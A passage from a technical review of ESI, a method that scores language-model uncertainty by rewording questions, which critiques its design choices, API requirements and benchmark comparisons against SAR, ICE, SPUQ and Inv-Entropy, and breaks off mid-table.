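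Limiting large values seems to matter more than symmetry. In the table, the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, is symmetric but has no upper limit, and on average it does no better than KL divergence. The squared Hellinger distance is both symmetric and bounded, and it closes most of the gap between KL divergence and the Hellinger distance. The squared version leads the unsquared one by 0.2 points on CoQA and AmbigQA, but this could be noise, since the unsquared version's own SciQ average differs by that much between this comparison and the main experiments.

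Replacing KL divergence with Hellinger distance also weakens the link to the theory. The standard inequality $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \ge 2 D_H(p, q)^2$ means that a large Hellinger distance implies a large KL divergence, but the KL divergence can also be large when the Hellinger distance is small. The average Hellinger distance therefore does not estimate the expected pairwise KL divergence, however many rewordings are used.

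### A worked example

We can compute a full score from the distributions above by treating each city as a one-token answer, so $N = 1$. There are two rewordings, so $L = 2$. The distances are 0.100 for A and 0.325 for B, which average 0.213. The weight is the entropy of the original distribution, which also happens to be 0.325. The score is 0.325 × 0.213, or about 0.069.

A score of 0.069 can't be interpreted on its own. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, but the weight can be as high as log 100, or about 4.6, so the score can exceed 1.

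Like the KL version, the score depends on which wording the user typed. With wording B as the original prompt, it would be 0.191, almost three times as high. Most of the increase comes from the weight, which rises from 0.325 to 0.693, while the average distance rises only from 0.213 to 0.276.

### Truncation to the most probable tokens

Most of the probability in a token distribution usually lies on a few tokens, so Li and colleagues keep only the top 100 to save computation. They work with logits, the raw scores that the model gives to tokens. The softmax function turns a set of logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

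$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Applying it to the 100 highest logits alone has the same effect as dropping all other tokens and rescaling what remains.

The top 100 tokens may differ between wordings, so Li and colleagues extend each list to the union of all the lists, which makes every distribution cover the same tokens. They then assign each token that was missing from a list a tenth of the smallest logit on that list, to smooth the distribution.

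This rule gives an impossible result when the smallest logit is negative. If the smallest logit is 12, the missing token gets 1.2, which makes it about 49,000 times less probable than the least probable token on the list. If the smallest logit is −5, the missing token gets −0.5, which makes it 90 times more probable than that token, but a token outside the top 100 can't be more probable than one inside it.

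The sign of a logit has no meaning of its own, because adding 20 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But that shift changes the fill for missing tokens, so two models with identical token distributions could get different ESI scores. The effect is probably small when the smallest logits are positive, since the missing tokens then get almost no probability. Anyone running the model on their own hardware can avoid the fill rule, because the forward pass gives the real logit of every token in the vocabulary.

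With Llama 3 8B and paraphrases, ESI's AUROC rose steadily with the number of tokens kept and levelled off after a few hundred. Li and colleagues report satisfactory results with 5 to 20 tokens. They conclude that ESI could work with closed models whose interfaces return a short list of likely tokens.

But such interfaces return log probabilities, which are never positive, so the published fill rule always makes a missing token more probable than the least probable token returned, when it should be less probable. Suppose the least probable token in a list of five has a log probability of −8, or about one in 3,000. A missing token would get −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.45 before rescaling and could be comparable to that of the leading answer. Users of these interfaces need a different rule, such as assigning missing tokens a fixed value below the smallest log probability returned.

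### Entropy weights

The weights $\alpha_t$ are meant to reduce the influence of uninformative tokens, such as "the" and "of". Li and colleagues took the idea from SAR, which measures how much each token contributes to the meaning of an answer. ESI instead uses entropy, which takes less compute, on the assumption that uninformative tokens tend to be predictable.

But informative tokens can be predictable too. If the model is sure of "Boston" under the original wording, that token gets almost no weight, even though it contains the whole answer. If the original distribution gives a one-token answer a probability of 1, the entropy and the score are both zero, however much the rewordings change the distribution.

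The entropy weight undermines one of the main reasons for rewording the question, which is to detect contradictory answers given with high confidence. For example, one model gives Boston a probability of 0.99 under the original wording and 0.01 under a single rewording, so its answers are confident and contradictory. A second model is less confident under both wordings, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50. The Hellinger distances are 0.895 and 0.227, which rank the first model as far more uncertain. Multiplying them by the entropy weights, 0.056 and 0.500, gives final scores of 0.050 and 0.113, which reverses the order. The KL version of ESI would have detected the first model's contradiction.

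The weights also make the score depend on the original prompt's entropy, although the score is supposed to isolate epistemic uncertainty. A model asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds may reasonably spread its probability over 20 equally good first tokens, which gives an entropy of 3.0. The same Hellinger distance then adds about nine times as much to the score as it would for the Babe Ruth question, where the entropy was 0.325. High entropy amplifies any change in the distributions, including harmless changes of style, though the score is still zero if the distributions don't change.

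ESI's weights don't sum to one, which is part of the problem. SAR scales its token weights so that they set only the relative importance of tokens within an answer. ESI instead divides by the number of tokens, so its weights also raise or lower the whole score. Dividing by the sum of the weights would still give little weight to words like "the", but it would remove the effect in the two-model example, where the single token would get a weight of 1. It would also help with wordy answers, because "Boston" would keep its full effect when it is the only uncertain token in a sentence.

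The experiments do not show whether the weights help. Li and colleagues vary the kind of rewording, the number of tokens kept, the distance, the threshold for counting an answer as correct, and the share of words that lose a letter, but they never remove the weights. Two comparisons would settle this: ESI with every $\alpha_t$ set to 1, and the average entropy along the greedy answer without rewording. The second matters because entropy alone predicts errors fairly well, so some of ESI's success may not come from rewording.

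The antonym test gives some indirect evidence about what the distances contribute. Swapping a word for its antonym changes the distances but not the weights, which depend only on the original prompt. The swap made the score much worse, so the distances do affect it. But noisy distances can make the score worse even when the weights are good, so the test doesn't show how much good distances improve on the weights alone.

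### Running time

Li and colleagues timed the letter-deletion version of ESI on Llama 3 8B with one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The table gives the average seconds per question.

| Method | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI with letter deletion | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| SAR | 0.177 | 0.197 | 0.265 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.240 | 0.301 | 0.403 |

ESI is three to five times as fast as SAR and four to seven times as fast as semantic entropy, even though it uses ten rewordings and SAR uses only five sampled answers. ESI is faster because it doesn't generate answers token by token or run a second model to compare their meanings, as the competing methods do. The gap is widest on TruthfulQA, probably because its longer answers slow generation but add little time to a teacher-forced pass.

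Li and colleagues leave the paraphrasing version of ESI out of these times, although it usually predicts errors best, because its speed depends on the size of the paraphrasing model. For a short factual answer, writing the paraphrases could easily take longer than the rest of the method. Five paraphrases of the Babe Ruth question come to roughly 100 tokens, and a model would have to write well over a thousand tokens per second to finish them in 0.06 seconds. DeepSeek-V2.5, which wrote the paraphrases, is also much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model in the timing test.

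The timings also omit CoQA, where each question comes with a long passage. Sampling methods use the same prompt every time, so they can process the passage once and reuse the result. Letter deletion changes the passage, so the model must process each version again from the first altered word onwards. Paraphrasing leaves the passage intact, so it avoids this reprocessing.

Using fewer rewordings reduces the computation needed. Li and colleagues report that two or three are enough to outperform the competing methods.

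### Access to token probabilities

ESI is a "grey-box" method, meaning it needs the model's output probabilities but not its parameters or internal activations. It needs the probabilities for the tokens of the answer that the model generates from the original prompt, and again for the same tokens when the user supplies that answer after a reworded prompt. Commercial interfaces seldom provide the second set.

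Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get both. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has a setting that returns the model's probabilities at each position of the input, as FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* describes.

Among commercial services in late 2026, companies that host open-weight models offer the best access. Together AI has an "echo" option that returns the prompt with its log probabilities, and users can request up to 20 tokens per position. Fireworks AI's *Create Completion* describes a similar option, with a default limit of five tokens, and another that returns only the last part of the prompt. The latter option suits ESI well because the answer is always at the end. Neither company says explicitly that it returns alternatives for supplied tokens as well as generated ones. A user should check this first, since ESI can't compute a distance from the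 probability of the supplied token alone.

Both companies offer this through an older type of interface that continues raw text. Fireworks AI notes that this interface does not apply a conversation template, so the user has to add the markers that separate the question from the model's reply. The newer chat interfaces tend to cover only generated tokens. Together AI's guide to log probabilities describes up to 20 alternatives for each generated token in chat, and DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* describes the same limit.

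The developers of the leading closed models offer less access. OpenAI once provided the input-token probabilities that ESI uses through its own echo option, but Li and colleagues report that providers have restricted these probabilities for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Create completion* still lists the option but names only three old models that work with that interface. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for all three, and OpenAI has since removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

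Even the probabilities of generated tokens are no longer available for every OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Turning off reasoning may also change the answer whose uncertainty the user wants to measure.

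Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return log probabilities for the tokens they generate, a feature Google described in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models, and was told that the removal was intentional. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for developers switching from OpenAI's software lists the request for log probabilities among the settings that its interface ignores.

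Access can be limited for open models too. Chauvin and colleagues (2026), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested the services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities on request. Those log probabilities were for generated tokens, so the share of endpoints that could support ESI efficiently is probably lower.

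If an interface returns probabilities only for generated tokens, the user can still compute ESI, but more slowly. For the first position of the answer, the user sends each reworded question and asks for a single token. For each later position, the user also supplies the answer so far and asks for the next token, which works only if the interface lets the model continue a partial reply. With five rewordings, a three-token answer takes 15 requests instead of the five needed with teacher forcing, while a single-token answer takes five with either method.

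Chauvin and colleagues found that commercial interfaces usually return different log probabilities for identical requests, so ESI can be above zero even when the wording hasn't changed. Hellinger distance is more sensitive to this noise than KL divergence, because it shrinks more slowly as two distributions approach each other. If the probability of Boston drifts from 0.90 to 0.91 between identical requests, the Hellinger distance is 12% as large as for a real fall from 0.90 to 0.80, while the KL divergence is less than 2% as large. Sending the original prompt several times would show how large a shift to expect from noise alone.

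## How well the score predicts wrong answers

Li and colleagues compared ESI with six competing scores. When it used paraphrases, ESI had a higher AUROC than all six for each of the four main models on all five question sets. Its lead varied widely between models. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication.

### The experiments

SciQ (1,000 questions) and TriviaQA (11,313) have one right answer per question, while AmbigQA (2,002) and TruthfulQA (817) often allow several. The model has to answer the questions in these four sets from memory, but CoQA (7,983) supplies a passage that contains the answer.

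The main models are Llama 2 chat 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B (B stands for billion parameters). Li and colleagues prompt each model to answer in one or a few words, and count the greedy answer as right if its BEM score is above 0.7. They run each method ten times with different samples or rewordings.

All six competing methods sample several answers to the original question. Besides semantic entropy and SAR, they include length-normalised predictive entropy, which divides each answer's log probability by its length. INSIDE measures how much the model's internal representations of the sampled answers vary. Semantic density estimates how closely the samples cluster in meaning around the answer in question. M.I. (mutual information) puts one answer into the prompt and measures how strongly it influences the next. SAR uses five samples per question and the others use ten.

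The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over the four main models.

| Method | SciQ | TriviaQA | CoQA | AmbigQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESI, paraphrases | 74.83 | 83.12 | 76.63 | 76.30 | 69.33 |
| ESI, letter deletion | 74.64 | 82.09 | 75.37 | 74.92 | 68.66 |
| SAR | 73.47 | 81.27 | 73.38 | 72.82 | 65.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 70.85 | 80.03 | 70.01 | 72.93 | 63.03 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 71.13 | 79.09 | 68.39 | 71.65 | 64.54 |
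| M.I. | 69.64 | 77.45 | 70.64 | 70.55 | 63.43 |
| Semantic density | 68.10 | 74.84 | 71.66 | 68.05 | 60.54 |
| INSIDE | 63.37 | 68.58 | 63.47 | 63.97 | 59.70 |

SAR is the strongest of the six overall. ESI beats it by 3.68 points on TruthfulQA, which means that out of 100 random pairs of a wrong and a right answer, ESI orders about four more correctly than SAR does. ESI still orders about 31 of the 100 incorrectly.

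The averages depend heavily on one model. With Llama 3 70B, the paraphrasing version beats SAR by 4.9 points on average across the five question sets. The lead is 3.2 points with Llama 2, 1.8 with Llama 3 8B and 1.0 with Mistral NeMo.

The results don't clearly support Li and colleagues' suspicion that ESI needs a large, well-trained model. ESI's AUROC is lower with Llama 3 70B than with Llama 3 8B on all five question sets, and its lead over SAR grows only because SAR's AUROC falls even more. Both scores may fall because the larger model's remaining errors are harder for any method to detect. ESI's second-largest lead also comes from the oldest model, which has only seven billion parameters.

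### Why the lead is larger on some question sets

Li and colleagues attribute the larger gains on AmbigQA and TruthfulQA to ESI's focus on epistemic uncertainty, since the competing methods also count the uncertainty that arises when a question has several good answers. For CoQA, they suggest that the passage makes the causal link between question and answer more explicit, so rewording disturbs correct answers less and they are easier to tell from wrong ones.

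They also tested three more recent models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 4B. The table compares the average lead of ESI with paraphrases over SAR in the two groups.

| Models | SciQ | TriviaQA | CoQA | AmbigQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four main models | 1.36 | 1.86 | 3.25 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| Three more recent models | 1.08 | 1.43 | 0.42 | 2.12 | 1.09 |

The average lead falls from 2.7 points to 1.2, and most of the pattern disappears. CoQA's gain, previously one of the largest, is now the smallest, and TruthfulQA's is about the same as SciQ's. Only AmbigQA's gain still stands out. The explanation for CoQA therefore looks doubtful, and only one of the two question sets supports the explanation for open questions.

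The results for M.I. give that second explanation some indirect support. M.I. is also meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but it assumes that repeated answers to one question should be independent, so any influence of one answer on the next is a sign of missing knowledge. M.I. does worse than SAR on average, but with the four main models the gap narrows from 3.8 points on SciQ and TriviaQA to about 2.2 on AmbigQA and TruthfulQA. It narrows similarly with the three more recent models.

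Other methods also appear to perform worse when a test mixes several sources of uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 methods in a basic setting and in three settings with additional sources. With Gemma 3 12B, every method had a lower AUROC in all three than in the basic one, and semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.804 to 0.707 when both additional sources were present. With Llama 3.1 8B, it fell only from 0.807 to 0.785, so the size of the problem ESI is meant to solve depends on the model.

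### Where ESI does not win

Seven models and five question sets give 35 comparisons between ESI and SAR. ESI with paraphrases scores lower than SAR in one of them, CoQA with Qwen2.5 14B (69.00 against 69.31). ESI with letter deletion scores lower in six, including CoQA with both Qwen models, by 2.0 and 2.5 points.

Semantic density is a stronger competitor on CoQA with those models. It scores 73.77 with Qwen2.5 14B, almost five points above ESI with paraphrases, and 70.97 with Qwen3 4B, where ESI scores 69.41. But it is one of the weakest methods with most other combinations of model and question set, so it would be hard to predict when to prefer it.

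The most informative comparison is with ICE, a method that Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024 and that also rewords the question. The version that Li and colleagues tested makes ten paraphrases of each question and samples ten answers to each. It groups the 100 answers by meaning, averages the ten paraphrases' distributions over those groups and computes the entropy of the average. ICE needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed models that don't return token probabilities.

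Li and colleagues ran ICE with the four main models, and it scored higher than ESI with paraphrases in six of the 20 comparisons. Three of these were on TriviaQA, where ICE scored 82.74 to ESI's 81.38 with Llama 2, 85.91 to 85.31 with Mistral NeMo and 85.74 to 85.19 with Llama 3 8B. The fourth was on TruthfulQA with Llama 3 8B, where ICE scored 71.77 to ESI's 69.58. The other two differences, 0.20 and 0.01 points, are effectively ties, especially as Li and colleagues ran ICE only once because of the computation it takes.

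The ESI paper attributes the TriviaQA results to the questions lacking aleatoric uncertainty, which removes the advantage of a score that ignores it. That can't be the full explanation, because SciQ questions also have a single right answer, yet ESI beats ICE on them with all four models, by 2.1 points on average.

ESI leads ICE by an average of 1.6 points over all 20 comparisons, and leads SAR by 2.7. ICE is therefore the stronger baseline, although Li and colleagues treat SAR as the state of the art. The comparison also suggests that some of ESI's success comes from rewording the question rather than from how it measures the change. The kind of entropy ICE uses scores 3.5 points lower on average when it is computed from only the original wording. But ICE also pools many more answers, so these results can't separate the effect of rewording from that of a larger sample.

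ESI's clearest advantage over ICE is cost, since it generates one answer per question instead of 100.

### How many rewordings the score needs

Li and colleagues also varied the number of rewordings for ESI and the number of sampled answers for the competing methods. ESI needed only two or three rewordings to outperform them. They explain that sampling methods must estimate the range of possible answers from a few examples. If a model gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, three samples have about an even chance of missing it. ESI takes the probability of that answer directly from the token distribution, so it can detect a change in that probability even if the answer is never sampled.

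Keeping the number of rewordings small matters most for the paraphrasing version, because a second model has to write them. Xin and colleagues report that their own method, which scores several wordings of each question, took between 22.7 and 83.4 times as long with six wordings as running the model once on the original question. These figures include the time to write the paraphrases.

### How certain the differences are

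Li and colleagues report small standard deviations. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3 8B, for example, ESI scores 69.58 with a standard deviation of 0.23. They mark ESI's lead over SAR as statistically significant in 18 of the 20 comparisons on the main models.

These standard deviations measure only the variation from repeatedly drawing from the same pool. For each question, Li and colleagues first build a fixed pool of 20 sampled answers, 40 versions with deleted letters or at least ten paraphrases, and each of the ten repetitions draws from it. If a repetition draws five different paraphrases from a pool of ten, any two repetitions share half their paraphrases on average, which makes the results look more stable than they would if each repetition used new paraphrases.

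A bigger problem is that all ten repetitions use the same questions, so they don't measure how much the AUROC would change with another set of questions of the same kind. Llama 3 8B answered about 255 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions correctly. For an AUROC of 70 with that many right and wrong answers, a standard formula gives a rough standard error of 1.9 points from the choice of questions, which is eight times the reported standard deviation.

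ESI's lead over SAR in this case is 1.56 points. The lead may well be real, because both scores use the same questions and part of the error cancels out in the comparison, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. TriviaQA has far more questions, and the same formula gives a standard error of only 0.4 points with Llama 2. ESI's lead of 1.93 points over SAR there is much more certain, as is ICE's lead of 1.36 points over ESI. The paper's largest average gain is on TruthfulQA, the smallest question set, so it is one of the least certain.

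*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) does measure this variation by repeatedly resampling the questions. It reports an AUROC of 0.737 for a score that perturbs the input, with a 95% interval of 0.717 to 0.763. With an interval that wide, most of the differences between ESI and SAR might not be detectable.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, handle comparisons better still. They resample the questions 1,000 times, compute both scores on each new set and report an interval for the difference. The same method would work for ESI without new model runs, because it needs only the existing scores and labels for each question.

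### How labels and answer length distort the comparison

AUROC also depends on an automatic judge's decisions about which answers are right. If the judge makes mistakes at random, every method's measured AUROC falls and the gaps between methods shrink, but their order stays the same. For example, if half of a model's answers are right and the judge mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and 0.75 as 0.70. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more serious because they can favour one method over another.

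*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) shows how large this effect can be. It labels the same answers once with Rouge-L and once with GPT-4o mini, which judges whether each answer is factually correct. The table shows AUROC for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google search questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer, and EigenScore is the score INSIDE uses.

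| Method | Rouge-L labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy is the worst of the three with one set of labels and the best with the other. Janiak and colleagues trust the language model's labels more because they matched human labels more closely. In a check of 200 answers, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83, compared with 0.57 for Rouge-L. The check deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

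Li and colleagues avoid Rouge-L for similar reasons. They also report that ESI stays ahead in most settings when they change the BEM threshold. This improves the evaluation, but a measure of similarity in meaning, such as BEM, may still be poor at identifying factual errors. Janiak and colleagues did not test BEM, but they found that BERTScore, another such measure, matched GPT-4o mini's labels less well than Rouge-L did.

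BEM may have trouble with TruthfulQA, where the reference answers are often full sentences and the models reply in a few words. It marks Llama 2 7B right 40.0% of the time, Llama 3 70B 39.3% and Llama 3 8B 31.2%, although the 70B model is well ahead of both smaller ones on AmbigQA and TriviaQA. Newer models may really repeat more misconceptions, but the labels may also depend on how each model phrases its answers. Human labels for a few hundred answers would help settle this, but Li and colleagues report none.

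Answer length is a likely cause of systematic errors. Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to be longer, so length alone predicts them fairly well. For Mistral 7B, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 across three question sets. That was better than perplexity, length-normalised entropy and EigenScore, and slightly below semantic entropy at 0.732.

A method may appear to detect uncertainty when it mostly detects long answers, particularly if the judge also tends to mark long answers wrong. ESI probably benefits less from this length effect than some of its competitors, because it divides by the number of tokens. Extra words therefore usually lower its score, while wrong answers should raise it. Asking for answers of one or a few words also limits how much length can vary. But Li and colleagues include no length baseline, so the size of the effect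 on their results is unknown. Agnimo and colleagues routinely include one.

### Whether the competitors were strong enough

ESI's lead also depends on how well the competing methods work. Semantic entropy, semantic density and ICE all depend on detecting when two answers mean the same thing, and Li and colleagues use a natural language inference model for this. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) argues that such models are badly suited to the task. For pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as a full sentence about France's capital and "It is Paris.", the models gave an average similarity of only 0.29.

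A replacement comparison model, trained to compare only the fact that answers the question, improved the AUROC in 120 of 126 tests when used in four existing methods. The best version averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest method without it. That eight-point gain is larger than ESI's average 4.7-point lead over semantic entropy. The gain might be smaller on ESI's question sets, since answers of a few words differ less in length. Still, a better comparison model could plausibly put ICE ahead of ESI.

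The tests also leave out methods that need little computation. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) compared SAR with perplexity on seven recent models and found that they performed about equally well on one question set. With Qwen3 14B, for example, SAR's AUROC was 0.894 and perplexity's was 0.895. Perplexity takes almost no extra computation because it uses only the probabilities from the answer the model has already given. If the two are usually this close, a lead of one or two points over SAR is also a lead of one or two points over perplexity. Li and colleagues do not report perplexity, so their results can't show whether the two are also close on their questions.

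The best method changes with the test, so comparing against a fixed set of competitors would not be enough. *The Origins of Stochasticity* compares 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming and finds that two measures of agreement between sampled answers, Deg and EigV, do best overall. In tests by Li and colleagues, a version of Deg scored below ESI with paraphrases in 19 of 20 comparisons. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 methods and found that the rankings vary substantially between tasks and models. None of the families of methods they describe involves rewording the question.

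### Newer models, long answers and reasoning

The newest model in the ESI experiments is Qwen3 4B, from 2025, and the largest is Llama 3 70B, from 2024. There appears to be no published test of ESI on a 2026 model. Recent comparisons on newer systems leave it out partly because it needs access to token probabilities. For example, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) includes DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, but covers only methods that don't use token probabilities.

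ESI also appears untested on long answers and on the reasoning many current models write before they answer. Xin and colleagues likewise leave free-form answers to future work. Li and colleagues suggest splitting a long answer into separate claims and scoring each one, a common approach, but don't try it.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Like ESI, its method keeps the model's answer fixed, changes the input slightly and measures how the token probabilities change. It changes the lists of numbers that represent the tokens in the question and the answer, rather than the wording. It either adds small random noise to these numbers or shifts them in the direction that makes the answer less likely, then looks for the tokens whose probabilities change most.

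Wen and colleagues tested whether the score can find the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. They collected 300 flawed solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to mathematics problems and flagged the 10% of steps with the highest scores. The flagged steps included the first error in 45% of solutions when the score used the directed shift, 40% when it used random noise, and at most 20% when token entropy was used instead.

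The advantage was smaller on harder science questions, where the solutions ran to about 2,000 tokens. With gpt-oss-20b, the directed shift found the first error in 32% of cases, random noise in 26%, and the best competing method in 23%. With Qwen3.5 27B, the directed shift found it in 36%, random noise in 29%, and the best competing method in 30%. These figures come from only 100 solutions per model.

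The method did poorly at finding false claims in biographies of famous people. Its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.68 across three models, while a method that checks each claim against several sampled biographies reached 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts often have little connection to the preceding text, so changing that text barely affects them. ESI could have the same weakness on long factual answers, although it does well on short ones.

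Reasoning is also a difficulty for ESI, because ESI keeps the model's whole output fixed. Suppose a model writes "so his last team was the Boston Braves" and then gives its answer. After that sentence, "Boston" will have a probability close to 1 however the question is worded. Any real uncertainty would have to appear earlier in the reasoning, where ESI would average it over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Generating new reasoning for each rewording would avoid this, but would also remove most of ESI's speed advantage.

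## Other scores built from reworded prompts

ESI needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. Other methods also reword the question but measure something else, such as differences between the texts of the answers, the spread of a pooled set of answers, or a gradient inside the model. Comparing texts requires the least access to the model, since it uses only the text of its answers.

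### Agreement between answer texts

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, proposed an early method of this kind. SPUQ ("sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification") makes $k$ changed versions of the original prompt $x_0$, collects one answer to each, and measures how well those answers agree with the original answer $y_0$:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(y_0, y_i)\, s(x_0, x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(x_0, x_i)}$$

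Here $s$ is a similarity between two texts, and $c$ is a confidence between 0 and 1. The changed prompts are paraphrases from ChatGPT, copies with meaningless extra tokens such as blank lines, or copies with a different system message. SPUQ can also change the model's temperature.

An example in the SPUQ paper asks whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is older, so the correct answer is yes, but GPT-3 output "No" with a probability of 92%. Repeating the question verbatim would mostly produce "No" again. Of four paraphrases, two produced "Yes" and two produced "No", so SPUQ gives a confidence of 0.50.

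The factor $s(x_0, x_i)$ guards against bad paraphrases by giving less weight to prompts that differ a lot from the original. ESI weights every rewording equally. But similarity in text doesn't always match similarity in meaning. If a rewording replaces one word with its antonym, a measure based on shared words would still give it a high weight because most of the words are the same.

Gao and colleagues also tried averaging the model's confidence in each of its answers, using either the answer's probability or a figure the model states when asked. This average can be high even when rewording the question changes the answer. In the Jay-Z example, the probabilities of the five answers are 0.92, 0.83, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.95, which average 0.92 even though the answers are not all the same.

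The main tests used five models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, on four question sets. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. SPUQ cut this error by about 50% on average relative to the baselines. On a news summarisation task, ChatGPT's error fell from 0.406 with ordinary sampling to 0.209 with SPUQ. Using more than about five prompts brought little further benefit.

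Some of that improvement probably comes from a higher temperature. Gao and colleagues tuned SPUQ's settings on 30 labelled questions at a time, and in all five rounds for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA they chose a temperature above the original 0.7. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence on every question, including those it gets right. That can improve calibration without making wrong answers easier to pick out.

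Cox and colleagues tested this objection with GPT-3.5. Raising the temperature improved error prediction but reduced accuracy, while paraphrasing improved error prediction with no loss of accuracy. Rewording therefore seems to have a benefit that raising the temperature alone does not.

### Entropy of questions given answers

Inv-Entropy, the method that Song and colleagues motivate with their argument from geometry, also compares texts, but it uses the similarities among all the questions and all the answers. Suppose there are $n+1$ wordings $x_0, \dots, x_n$ with answers $y_0, \dots, y_n$. The method builds two tables of probabilities:

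$$P_x[i,j] = \frac{s(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_k s(x_i, x_k)}, \qquad P_y[i,j] = \frac{s(y_i, y_j)}{\sum_k s(y_i, y_k)}$$

Each table describes a random walk, a process that hops from one item to another and prefers similar items. Inv-Entropy starts at an answer, takes one step among the answers and then one among the questions. The probability of ending at question $i$ after starting from answer $j$ is

$$P(x_i \mid y_j) = \sum_k P_y[j,k]\, P_x[k,i]$$

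Let $q_i$ be the probability of starting from answer $i$ and ending at the question that produced it. The score is then

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

To allow for random variation in the answers, the method collects several answers to each wording, repeatedly draws one answer per wording, scores each set, and averages the scores.

For four wordings of the Babe Ruth question, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the others, the score is 1.39 if all four answers are identical. If two answers are "Boston" and two are "New York", and these have zero similarity, it is 1.41. If all four answers are completely different, it is 1.44. The score correctly rises as the answers disagree more, but only by about 0.05 in total.

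The range of scores shrinks to zero as the rewordings get closer in meaning. If every pair of questions has a similarity of 1, the second step is equally likely to end at any question, so the score is 1.39 whatever the model answers. Inv-Entropy therefore needs questions that differ measurably from one another, while the argument for ESI requires rewordings with exactly the same meaning. The questions also can't differ too much, because at a similarity of 0.1, four unrelated answers score 0.81, which is lower than the score for four identical answers.

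This may explain why the method does better with its own question generator, a genetic algorithm called GAAP. GAAP starts by making copies of the question, in each of which it deletes one keyword or replaces it with a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term. In each round it favours the copies closest to the original, cuts them into segments, recombines the segments at random and makes further substitutions. It then samples from early and late rounds, so the final questions range from lightly to heavily changed.

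On three question sets and two models, GAAP gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases every time. But GAAP can easily change the question's meaning. For example, deleting "last" from the Babe Ruth question would make "the Yankees" a correct answer. Song and colleagues accept that some versions will change in meaning and rely on the similarity weights to limit the effect.

With GPT-3.5 and ordinary paraphrases, Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC among the compared methods on all five question sets, from 0.695 on grade-school mathematics to 0.788 on TriviaQA. Most of its leads over the best competitor were between 0.01 and 0.06, about the size of the stated margins of error. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the lead was larger, with Inv-Entropy at 0.780 and the best competitor at 0.648. That lead depended on asking each wording several times. With one answer per wording, Inv-Entropy's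 score fell to 0.604.

The scores for one baseline, kernel language entropy, also look wrong. This method measures how varied the sampled answers are, and it scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on all five sets. Scores this far below 0.5 on every set suggest that someone reversed the sign. Reversing it back would give 0.64 to 0.67, which would be closer to Inv-Entropy's scores but would not beat them on any set.

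Song and colleagues also propose a test that needs no correct answers. It measures how often a score rises with temperature. Over four increasing temperatures, Inv-Entropy rose at every step for 14% to 31% of questions, depending on the question set, and semantic entropy did so for 2% to 4%. Scores do better on this test if they are sensitive to random decoding, so it is a poor way to judge a score meant to isolate missing knowledge.

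### Results on newer models

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (June 2026) tests both methods on four models (two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini). It uses 500 questions per dataset, each in its original form and four rewritten versions. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over the four models. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts. SelfCheckGPT measures how far repeated answers to the original question contradict the answer under test.

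| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
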